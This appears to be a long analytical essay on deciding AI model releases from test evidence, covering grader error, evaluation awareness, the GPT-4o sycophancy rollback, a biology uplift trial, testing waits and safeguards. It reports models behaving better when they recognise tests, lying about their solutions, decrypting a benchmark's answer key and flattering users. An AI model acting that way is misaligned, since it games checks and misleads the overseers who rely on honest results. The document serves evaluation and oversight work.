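*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from conversations that people have also graded. The size of that sample limits the accuracy of the correction. Suppose people check 100 harmless conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged two. The 95% Wilson interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 7%, so 300 safe runs could produce about 2 to 21 false flags. All 12 flags in the example could therefore be false. To settle the question, people would need to grade more conversations, because running the model another 300 times wouldn't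 narrow the interval for f.

The correction for grader errors also becomes less reliable as the share of misbehavior the grader catches (s) gets closer to the share of harmless runs it flags (f). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the variance grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (s − f)². A grader that catches 80% of misbehavior and flags 2% of harmless runs makes the standard error about 1.3 times as large, while one that catches 40% and flags 20% makes it five times as large. The paper also warns against applying one calibration to several models, because a grader may make different mistakes on each.

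When the grader flags only a dozen conversations, having people read them all is quicker than correcting the rate with a formula. Finding misbehavior that the grader missed is harder. If people read 100 unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of all unflagged conversations could still contain misbehavior, which is more than the 2% rate at which a dangerous model misbehaves in the running example.

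The effect of grading errors depends on which cases the grader misses. If it misses half of all cases at random, a 2% rate of misbehavior looks like 1%, and the likelihood ratio for 300 clean runs is 0.05 instead of 0.002. More runs can make up for that. But if the grader never recognizes one kind of misbehavior, such as a subtle lie about test results, a model that misbehaves only in that way will pass every time. Testers can check for this by giving the grader examples of each kind of misbehavior.

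Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed conversations that a grader had flagged as cheating, and the flags looked like false alarms. A closer reading showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

The grader may also favor its own family of models. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written the transcript. A bias this small can matter only for conversations close to the pass mark, and using a grader from another company would avoid this particular bias.

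### When the released version is different

In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported observations from September 23 about an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later, on November 9. Changes to the model during such a gap can bias a result in either direction. Further training may make the model more capable, so that the test underestimates the danger, or it may remove a bad behavior that the test found, so that the test overestimates the danger.

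Safeguards can also change how a model behaves, sometimes for the worse. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to the public as Fable 5.1, with filters that hand some risky conversations to older Claude models. In the behavioral audit, the full system scored slightly worse than the model alone because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the older models are less able to help with anything dangerous, so the worse score doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

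Repeating 100 of the original scenarios on the final version would probably reveal a rise in misbehavior from 2% to 15%, but not from 2% to 4%. It is better to run the full test on the version people will use, including its filters and standing instructions, and to repeat it after any later change.

### Models that recognize a test

In one scenario in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A machine was about to dispense it, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behavior would be, then decided to alert someone but not to intervene. Nobody can tell from this run what it would have done in a real pharmacy.

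Models don't always mention that they have recognized a test, so Anthropic also looks for signs in their internal activity. It has published very different figures.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Model turns in test conversations | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Whole test conversations | 28.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Model turns in real coding sessions | 0.3% |
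| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Test transcripts in which awareness affected a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | Same measure as for Mythos 5.2 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Same measure | 35% |
| Opus 5 | Same measure | 32% |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. Awareness in one turn counts for the whole conversation, which is why the second figure is much higher than the first. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 suggests a recent increase when compared with the three other models on the same measure, but it doesn't mean awareness has risen sixfold since April, because the figures for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 come from different methods.

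For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three methods of measuring whether the model was aware of being tested. One measured internal activity linked to testing, another turned that activity into words, and the third asked the model afterward how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three distinguished tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly. Scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness. The first method scored these scenarios much like real use, but the other two still distinguished them from it, so testers who used only the first could wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

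None of these figures measures how much better or worse a model behaves because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 figure. A transcript counts toward the 43% if a judge model finds that awareness shaped "a substantive choice", whether that choice was safer or more dangerous than the alternative.

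Anthropic has tested the effect more directly by dampening the internal activity linked to test awareness. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misbehavior, especially helping people with harmful requests. Dampening unrelated activity had less effect. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Overall, the model still misbehaved less than two older Claude models without dampening. Mythos 5 also showed modest increases in misbehavior. Test awareness therefore seems to have made the models look somewhat better behaved than they are, though the dampening may not have removed it completely.

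peralice added a line to one scenario telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a scenario built to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a dangerous model's rate of misbehavior fell in the same proportion during tests, from 2% to 0.4%, the likelihood ratio for 300 clean runs would be 0.29 instead of 0.002.

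Results for other models are mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to change its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that think they are being tested for ability from those that think they are being tested for safety. Both groups refused more often than models that showed no awareness, but the study doesn't establish that awareness caused the refusals.

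Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous. In some transcripts, an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to believe it was in a fake setting and took an unauthorized action, although Anthropic doesn't say that the belief caused the action. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognized a test of its ability to find obscure facts online and decrypted the answers. This raised its score without showing that it was better at searching, though the ability to decrypt an answer key is also worrying.

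If a model can tell when it is being tested, whether more runs help depends on which scenarios it recognizes. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it doesn't recognize as tests and never in those it does. If it recognizes a random 43% of scenarios, testers can make up for this with about 75% more runs. If it recognizes every scenario that would otherwise tempt it to misbehave, more runs won't help.

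One real concern is that a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those in which it faces shutdown. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's safety scores in those scenarios and in others, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a model that behaved well because it recognized the test would also score well.

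The quickest check is to run the same scenarios with and without an announcement that they are a test, as peralice did. A large drop in misbehavior with the announcement is a warning. No drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the test both times. Basing scenarios on real work reduces awareness, but some situations are suspicious however carefully testers write them. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a purchasing assistant receives a request for weapons-grade nuclear material. A model might also suspect a test if it received that request in real use, and then its suspicion would not harm the evaluation. Anthropic says it can't yet tell whether this is the case.

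### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed the company's tests.

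OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then tested the combined model in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

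Experts at OpenAI also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it chose to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and its longer account of May 2 called the launch "the wrong call".

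A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. The test measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A sycophantic model was therefore at least as likely to do well as a sound one, so a good result was no evidence against sycophancy. The test also counted the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used to train the model, so it had the same weakness as the training.

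How much weight OpenAI should have given its experts' unease beforehand depends on how often they felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that. Companies rarely write about launches that went well despite a tester's doubts. OpenAI had also made only five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it the previous May, so even a complete record would have given only a rough estimate.

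An example with invented numbers shows how informative the experts' unease had to be to justify a delay. Suppose 2% of updates that pass the other tests have a serious problem, and launching a bad update does 20 times as much harm as delaying a good one. Unease then justifies a delay if its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often experts feel it about bad updates than about good ones, is above about 2.5. If they are uneasy about 80% of bad updates, they must be uneasy about less than a third of good ones.

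Vague doubts about tone may well be more common than that, so the unease alone was weak evidence. But OpenAI knew before the launch that it had added a reward based on user ratings and had no test for sycophancy, a known risk. These facts made a hidden problem more likely than usual. A short delay would also have done little harm, because the old version worked and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. The unease was therefore enough reason to delay the launch for a few days while OpenAI asked the experts what felt wrong and tested for it, but not to abandon the update.

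OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results look good. If it also records these impressions before every launch and compares them with what happens afterward, it will eventually learn how well they predict problems.

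## When waiting for a slower test is worth it

OpenAI could have delayed the GPT-4o update by a few days without losing much. An eight-week delay would be harder to justify, because users go without a better product and competitors catch up. Whether a company should wait that long depends on how much better the slower test is and how much the company and its users lose each week.

### One week or eight

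In the running example, the stronger fast test catches 80% of dangerous models, fails 10% of safe ones and is worth $2.05 million. Suppose it takes one week, while a slower test takes eight weeks but catches 95% of dangerous models and fails only 2% of safe ones. If the company acts on the slower test's result, it has a 0.5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, which adds $0.50 million to its expected loss, and a 1.8% chance of holding a safe one, which adds $0.09 million. The expected loss falls from $4.50 million to $0.59 million, so the slower test is worth $3.91 million.

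Let w be the cost of a week's delay. The fast test is then worth 2.05 − w and the slow one 3.91 − 8w, so the slow test is better if

7w < 3.91 − 2.05 = 1.86

This means that waiting pays if a week costs less than about 0.27, or $270,000.

The company can check its estimate of the loss from a week's delay against the loss of 5 from never releasing a safe model. If the loss of 5 builds up evenly until a successor replaces the model, the loss per week is 0.27 for a model with a useful life of about 19 weeks. A model with a longer life justifies the slow test. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. With a life that short, the loss per week is nearly 0.5 and the fast test is better.

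The calculation includes the full loss from every week of waiting, even if the company never releases the model. If it counted only weeks of delay in releasing a safe model, the limit would be about 0.30. The size of the loss from releasing a dangerous model matters more. If that loss were 200 instead of 100, the fast test would be worth 0.05 and the slow one 3.41, and the slow test would be better even if the loss per week of waiting were 0.4.

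### Running the fast test first

The company can also start both tests together, look at the fast result after a week, and decide whether to wait seven more weeks for the slow one. For now, we assume that the two tests' errors are independent.

When a model fails the fast test, the company holds it, and the remaining expected loss is 0.45, all from safe models that failed by mistake. Waiting for the slow test reduces this loss by only 0.04. The slow test would clear nearly all of those safe models but also one in 20 of the dangerous ones, and releasing a dangerous model causes 20 times the loss of holding a safe one. A model that fails the fast test and passes the slow one still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 4.8% threshold, so releasing it is hardly better than holding it.

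Models that pass the fast test account for a remaining expected loss of 2.00, all of it from dangerous models that the company is about to release. Waiting for the slow test cuts this loss by 1.82, because the slow test catches 95% of those models. Since 83% of models pass the fast test, waiting adds an average of 0.83 × 7 = 5.8 weeks per model. It is worth it if each week of delay adds a loss of less than about 0.31.

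| Plan | Value before delay | Average wait in weeks | Net value if a week costs 0.10 | If it costs 0.25 | If it costs 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast test only | 2.05 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Slow test only | 3.91 | 8.0 | 3.11 | 1.91 | −0.09 |
| Slow test after a fail | 2.09 | 2.2 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Slow test after a pass | 3.87 | 6.8 | 3.19 | 2.17 | 0.46 |

Running the slow test only on models that pass the fast one is also better than relying on the slow test alone, unless the loss from each week of delay is less than about 0.03. The company gives up very little accuracy and avoids a seven-week wait for every model that fails the fast test.

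Doctors usually do the opposite. They follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy and send everyone else home, because few of the people they screen have cancer. A company with a prior of 2% is in a similar position. Following up models that fail would reduce its loss by 0.40, and would be worthwhile if each week of delay added less than about 0.50 to the loss. Following up models that pass would reduce its loss by 0.29, but the company would have to wait for 89% of its models, so this would be worthwhile only if each week of delay added less than about 0.05. A company should therefore work out the remaining loss after each result before deciding which results to follow up.

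The gain from following up passes shrinks if both tests share a blind spot, a systematic error that a longer test may not remove. If the tests' mistakes are independent, the slow test misses 5% of the dangerous models that passed the fast one. If the fast test also misses every dangerous model that the slow test misses, that share rises to a quarter, and the saving falls from 1.82 to 1.42. The two-stage plan is then never best. The company should rely on the slow test alone if a week costs less than 0.27, and on the fast test alone otherwise. A slow test that uses a different method, such as a trial with people after a set of scripted scenarios, is less likely to share the blind spot.

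### Waiting with the model held or in use

So far, the company has kept the model out of use while it waits. If people are using the model, each week of waiting also risks harm. Suppose the loss of 100 from a dangerous model builds up evenly over 50 weeks, or 2 a week. After a fail on the fast test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 47%, so the expected loss from a week of use is 0.94. After a pass, the chance is 2.4% and the expected loss is about 0.05.

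If holding the model costs 0.25 a week, the company would therefore do better to release it once it passes the fast test, while the slow test continues. This works only if the company can still recall the model and no single use could cause most of the harm. A partial release, for example to a few customers, is an option between holding the model and releasing it fully.

A company may use a model heavily even while the public can't. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three dangers that testing before public release doesn't prevent: someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals of its own while it works for the company. Theft is a risk even if nobody is using the model. So a company holds a model, in the sense of the running example, only if it guards the model well and uses it for nothing except testing.

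*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay argues that such a delay lets internal use continue, which is more dangerous than public use because a misaligned model that helps to build its successor can pass on its goals long before the public sees either of them. Meanwhile, outside researchers can't study the model and the public doesn't learn what AI can do. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

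The essay concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research. It also rates the danger from Mythos as low, but someone more worried about cyberattacks may disagree. The right kind of wait depends on what the test is for. Keeping the model from the public during the test prevents most of the harm if the fear is that strangers will use it to make a weapon, but almost none if the fear is that it will sabotage the company's research.

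### How results go stale

A slow test may also finish after its result has stopped being useful. Suppose there is a chance s that the company has changed the model so much by then that the verdict might as well come from a different model, and that the company can't tell whether this has happened. The value of the slow test is then about

3.91 − 8.8 × s

A 10% chance of a stale result lowers the slow test's value to about 3.0. At 21%, the slow test is worth no more than the fast one, even if the delay itself does no harm. At about 44%, it is worth nothing, because the company would release too many untested models based on an outdated pass.

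UK AISI lists three kinds of events that should prompt new tests: a model exceeds the best general performance seen so far, the developer makes a significant change such as adding web search or a longer context window, or someone outside the company finds a better way to use such models. The third can suddenly make a passing result out of date, even if the developer changes nothing.

The growth in METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how quickly test results go out of date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, the best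 models' time horizon grows by less than 5% during a one-week test and by about 43% during an eight-week one.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But a doubling doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

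Forecasts don't remove the need to test again. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon measured was about five hours, Cotra guessed that the best would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works there, called the January forecast much too conservative. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. A company that used the January forecast to decide when to retest would probably have waited too long.

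### The biology trial of 2025

A trial of AI help in the laboratory shows both the benefit of a slow test and the problem that its results become dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether high scores on biology tests mean that a model can help a beginner do the physical work. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, they had 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempt five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

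An independent statistician assigned the participants at random. One group of 77 had the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet alone. Neither group got a protocol, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three of the tasks, which together model the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

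Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that the models cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The results on individual tasks look slightly better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74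 to 2.6. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small for its main question because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

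A likelihood ratio shows how much the main result should count in a decision. Nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, they should have split about evenly between the two groups. That split is about 0.42 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of success as if it has no effect, and about 0.16 times as probable if AI triples them. The company in the running example needs a ratio below 0.45 to justify release. The main result would have been enough if the company defined a dangerous model as one that triples a beginner's odds. It would have been barely enough if the definition were doubling them, and the AI group's faster progress through the steps would probably have reversed that conclusion.

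Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, six months after the last session. At METR's rate, the best models' time horizon would have tripled in that time, and by early December 2026 it would have grown about twentyfold. METR mostly measures software tasks, so these figures don't carry over to laboratory work, but they suggest that the models had changed a great deal. The newest model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last week. By February, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

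When the trial was published, its results were still evidence that the models of mid-2025 had probably not given beginners a large advantage, which mattered for any decision about leaving those models on sale. The results were also a reason to lower somewhat the prior probability that the next model would give beginners a large advantage, and to doubt that a high score on a biology quiz means much in a laboratory. They could not count as a pass for a model released that month. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

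### What outlasts a model generation

Evidence that a model can do something stays relevant longer than evidence that it can't, because the next model is usually more capable. The main finding was of the second kind, so newer models could make it outdated. If the AI group had instead done three times as well as the other group, a decision-maker in February could have assumed that newer models would help at least as much, unless their developers had added safeguards.

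What a trial shows about people and tasks also remains useful, even if every result about the 2025 models is obsolete. Hong and colleagues found that, compared with what experts had expected, growing cells was easier for beginners and assembling DNA was much harder. Researchers can use the 6.6% success rate without AI to choose the size of the next trial, which would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They can also record progress step by step, which revealed differences that the final success rates did not show.

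Rates of misbehavior probably carry over partly from one model to the next. The previous model's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as OpenAI's forecasts did, so old rates evidently have some predictive value. But in peralice's scenario, Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than Fable 5.1. A company can reasonably use the last model's rate as part of its prior, but it should rerun the scenarios before relying on that rate. Rerunning them is quick because the scenarios and graded examples already exist.

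### Fixed testing periods

A company that bears the cost of a delay but not the harm to outsiders won't wait long enough, which is the main argument for having governments set a testing period. A US order of June 2, 2026 provides for a period of up to 30 days, cut from 90 in the draft.

In the running example, the cut to 30 days leaves enough time for the fast test but not the slow one, whereas 90 days would leave nearly five weeks to spare after the slow one. But if each week of waiting loses 0.25, waiting 90 days loses 3.2, most of the slow test's value of 3.91, while waiting 30 days loses 1.1. Thirty days is a defensible limit if tests that need longer are rare or if each week of waiting loses a lot. It is too short if the decision depends on something that only a trial with people can measure. Even 90 days would have covered little more than the laboratory sessions of Hong and colleagues.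 A limit of "up to" 30 days also guarantees no minimum, so it may do little to help if a company gives a tester only three days.

That has happened. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents with human spot checks, lists how long outside testers had with various models. METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks on GPT-5. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. That is about four weeks, which would just fit within the American limit.

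A minimum wait before internal use addresses the dangers that delaying public release does not. In the November proposal by annawang, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. The developer could keep training during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

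On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days and may extend that period over time. It attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure. Amodei's wait covers less than annawang's because it applies only to research that makes future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment for models that advance the frontier.

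A required wait reduces the extra delay from a slower test. Without one, an eight-week test takes seven weeks longer than a one-week test. If a company must hold the model for 14 days anyway, the one-week test adds no delay and the eight-week test adds six weeks. With a 60-day wait, the eight-week test adds no delay either, so the company has no reason to settle for the weaker evidence. Each company also loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too, because none of them loses its place. This may be why Amodei wants a law and adopts a much shorter period while there isn't one. A week does seem to matter a lot at the frontier. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial".

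The objection to a fixed wait is that it delays risky and harmless models alike. In the running example, an eight-week wait for the slow test isn't worth it if the loss from each week of delay exceeds about 0.49, and the limit is far lower for a model with a very low prior. annawang's proposal reduces the problem by covering only models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A wait could also end when the testers meet a condition, such as a set number of clean runs, though a company would then benefit from an easy condition. Either kind of wait helps only if someone uses the time to test.

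Amodei's wait is also meant to slow down AI that improves itself, but the effect may be smaller than it appears. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the wait into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the best AI model that had already finished its wait. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The forecasting model is speculative, and even if its figures are right, 60 days is still long enough for a much better test.

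### Testing during development

Testers can avoid much of the delay by starting earlier. If the eight-week test begins seven weeks before the model is finished, the company waits only one week. But the tested version differs from the final one, so the result may not apply to the final one. In the running example, if each week of delay subtracts 0.25 and there is a 10% chance that the result doesn't apply, the early test has a net value of about 2.8, compared with 1.9 for starting when the model is finished. Testing early is better than the one-week test as long as the chance that the result doesn't apply is below about 21%.

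Apollo Research also argues for starting early because a test of the final version could not have prevented OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which came from a model still in development. Apollo points out that the danger depends on a company's procedures as well as its model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to a warning. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't check these.

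Apollo and others therefore want embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can elicit such behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In four months, a team can follow a problem from one model version to the next and study ordinary internal work as well as staged scenarios.

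The arrangement has weaknesses. It takes a lot of staff time, with six people spending four months at one company, and outsiders never know a training run as well as the people who built it. Apollo Research responds that outside evaluators can specialize in detecting deception and use that expertise at several developers, provided that more than one lets them in. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) admits that the work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

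Another worry is that evaluators may be too close to the company. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find. They also ask companies to take in several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has met part of this by signing with four organizations and letting Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but shares the complaint about narrow access, since OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. An evaluator with narrower access may still find a serious problem and give the company a good reason to stop, but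 a finding of no problem is weaker evidence because the evaluator may not have been allowed to look in the right place.

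## Matching the action to the strength of the evidence

A company that can't show its model is safe can still release it with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who ban the people making them. Safeguards do little damage if the model turns out to be harmless, so a company can adopt them on weaker evidence of danger than it would need to shelve the model.

### A third option in the running example

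Suppose a release with safeguards loses 20 if the model is dangerous, because the safeguards stop most of the harm but not all of it. If the model is safe, it loses 1, because the filters cost money and block some harmless requests. The other losses stay the same, at 100 for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and 5 for holding a safe one. If p is the probability of danger, the expected losses are

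full release: 100 × p

release with safeguards: 20 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

hold: 5 × (1 − p)

Full release is best when the chance of danger is below 1.2%, safeguards are best from there up to 16.7%, and holding is best above that. When the company could only release or hold, it switched to holding at 4.8%.

At the 10% prior, releasing with safeguards has an expected loss of 2.9, compared with 4.5 for holding and 10 for full release. Without any test results, the company should therefore release the model with safeguards. The table shows how this changes the value of the tests from earlier sections, including the one that catches 95% of dangerous models but fails 40% of safe ones.

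| Test | Value with two options | Value with three | Best action after a pass | Best action after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 2.05 | 1.24 | Safeguards | Hold |
| Weaker | 0 | 0.64 | Safeguards | Hold |
| Jumpy | 2.20 | 0.60 | Full release | Hold |
| Perfect | 4.50 | 2.90 | Full release | Hold |

The stronger test loses value because safeguards already prevent much of the loss that it used to prevent. The weaker test gains value because it can now change the company's decision. When the default was to hold the model, neither a pass nor a fail on the weaker test could change that. Now the default is to release with safeguards, and a fail raises the chance of danger to 36%, which is enough to make the company hold the model instead.

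All this assumes that the safeguards work. If a dangerous model with safeguards still caused a loss of more than 36, holding would be the better choice at the 10% prior. A company that lets people download its model may not be able to rely on safeguards at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards are easier to remove from such models.

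### Triggering caution and lifting it

With the 10% prior, a fail justifies holding the model if a dangerous model is at least 1.8 times as likely to fail as a safe one. A pass justifies removing the safeguards only if a dangerous model is less than 11% as likely to pass as a safe one. The stronger test easily meets the first condition, since a dangerous model is 8 times as likely to fail it as a safe one. It doesn't meet the second, because a dangerous model is 22% as likely to pass it as a safe one, which is twice the limit.

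The two conditions differ so much because one mistake causes a much larger loss than the other. Holding a safe model instead of releasing it with safeguards adds 4 to the loss. Removing the safeguards from a dangerous model adds 80, while removing them from a safe model reduces the loss by only 1.

Fast tests of misbehavior widen the gap. A single confirmed case of serious misbehavior can be strong evidence of danger. But if the test has the 20% blind spot from the earlier example, no number of clean runs would justify removing the safeguards.

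Sometimes a quick test can justify relaxing safeguards but not adding them. Suppose the prior chance of danger is 7% and the company uses the jumpy test. A fail raises it to only 15%, and the company keeps its safeguards, as it would have without the test. A pass lowers it to 0.6%, so the company can remove them.

Simple tests of ability often give better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations from "rule-in" ones. A rule-out evaluation sets tasks that any dangerous model should manage, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous. Rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is dangerous, are harder and more complex to run, and typically involve trials with people. They may not be ready when a model becomes too capable for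 the simple tests to rule out danger.

### Warning thresholds

A company that waits until a test shows a model has reached a worrying level will usually act too late, because the test may underestimate the model, and the model or its successor may improve before the next test. Companies therefore set a warning threshold below that level.

Gekker and colleagues recommend testing whether a model is within a margin of the critical level, as well as whether it has reached that level. In their example of an attack on a power plant, a model is dangerous if it can write code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. How far below 10% the warning should be set depends on the number of runs. With 50 runs, one success is enough for a warning, because the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is then 10.5%. With 500 runs, the model can succeed in up to 36 (7.2%) before the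 upper end reaches 10%.

Growth calls for a further margin. When ability grows by a steady percentage,

warning threshold = level of concern ÷ (possible measurement error × growth before the next test)

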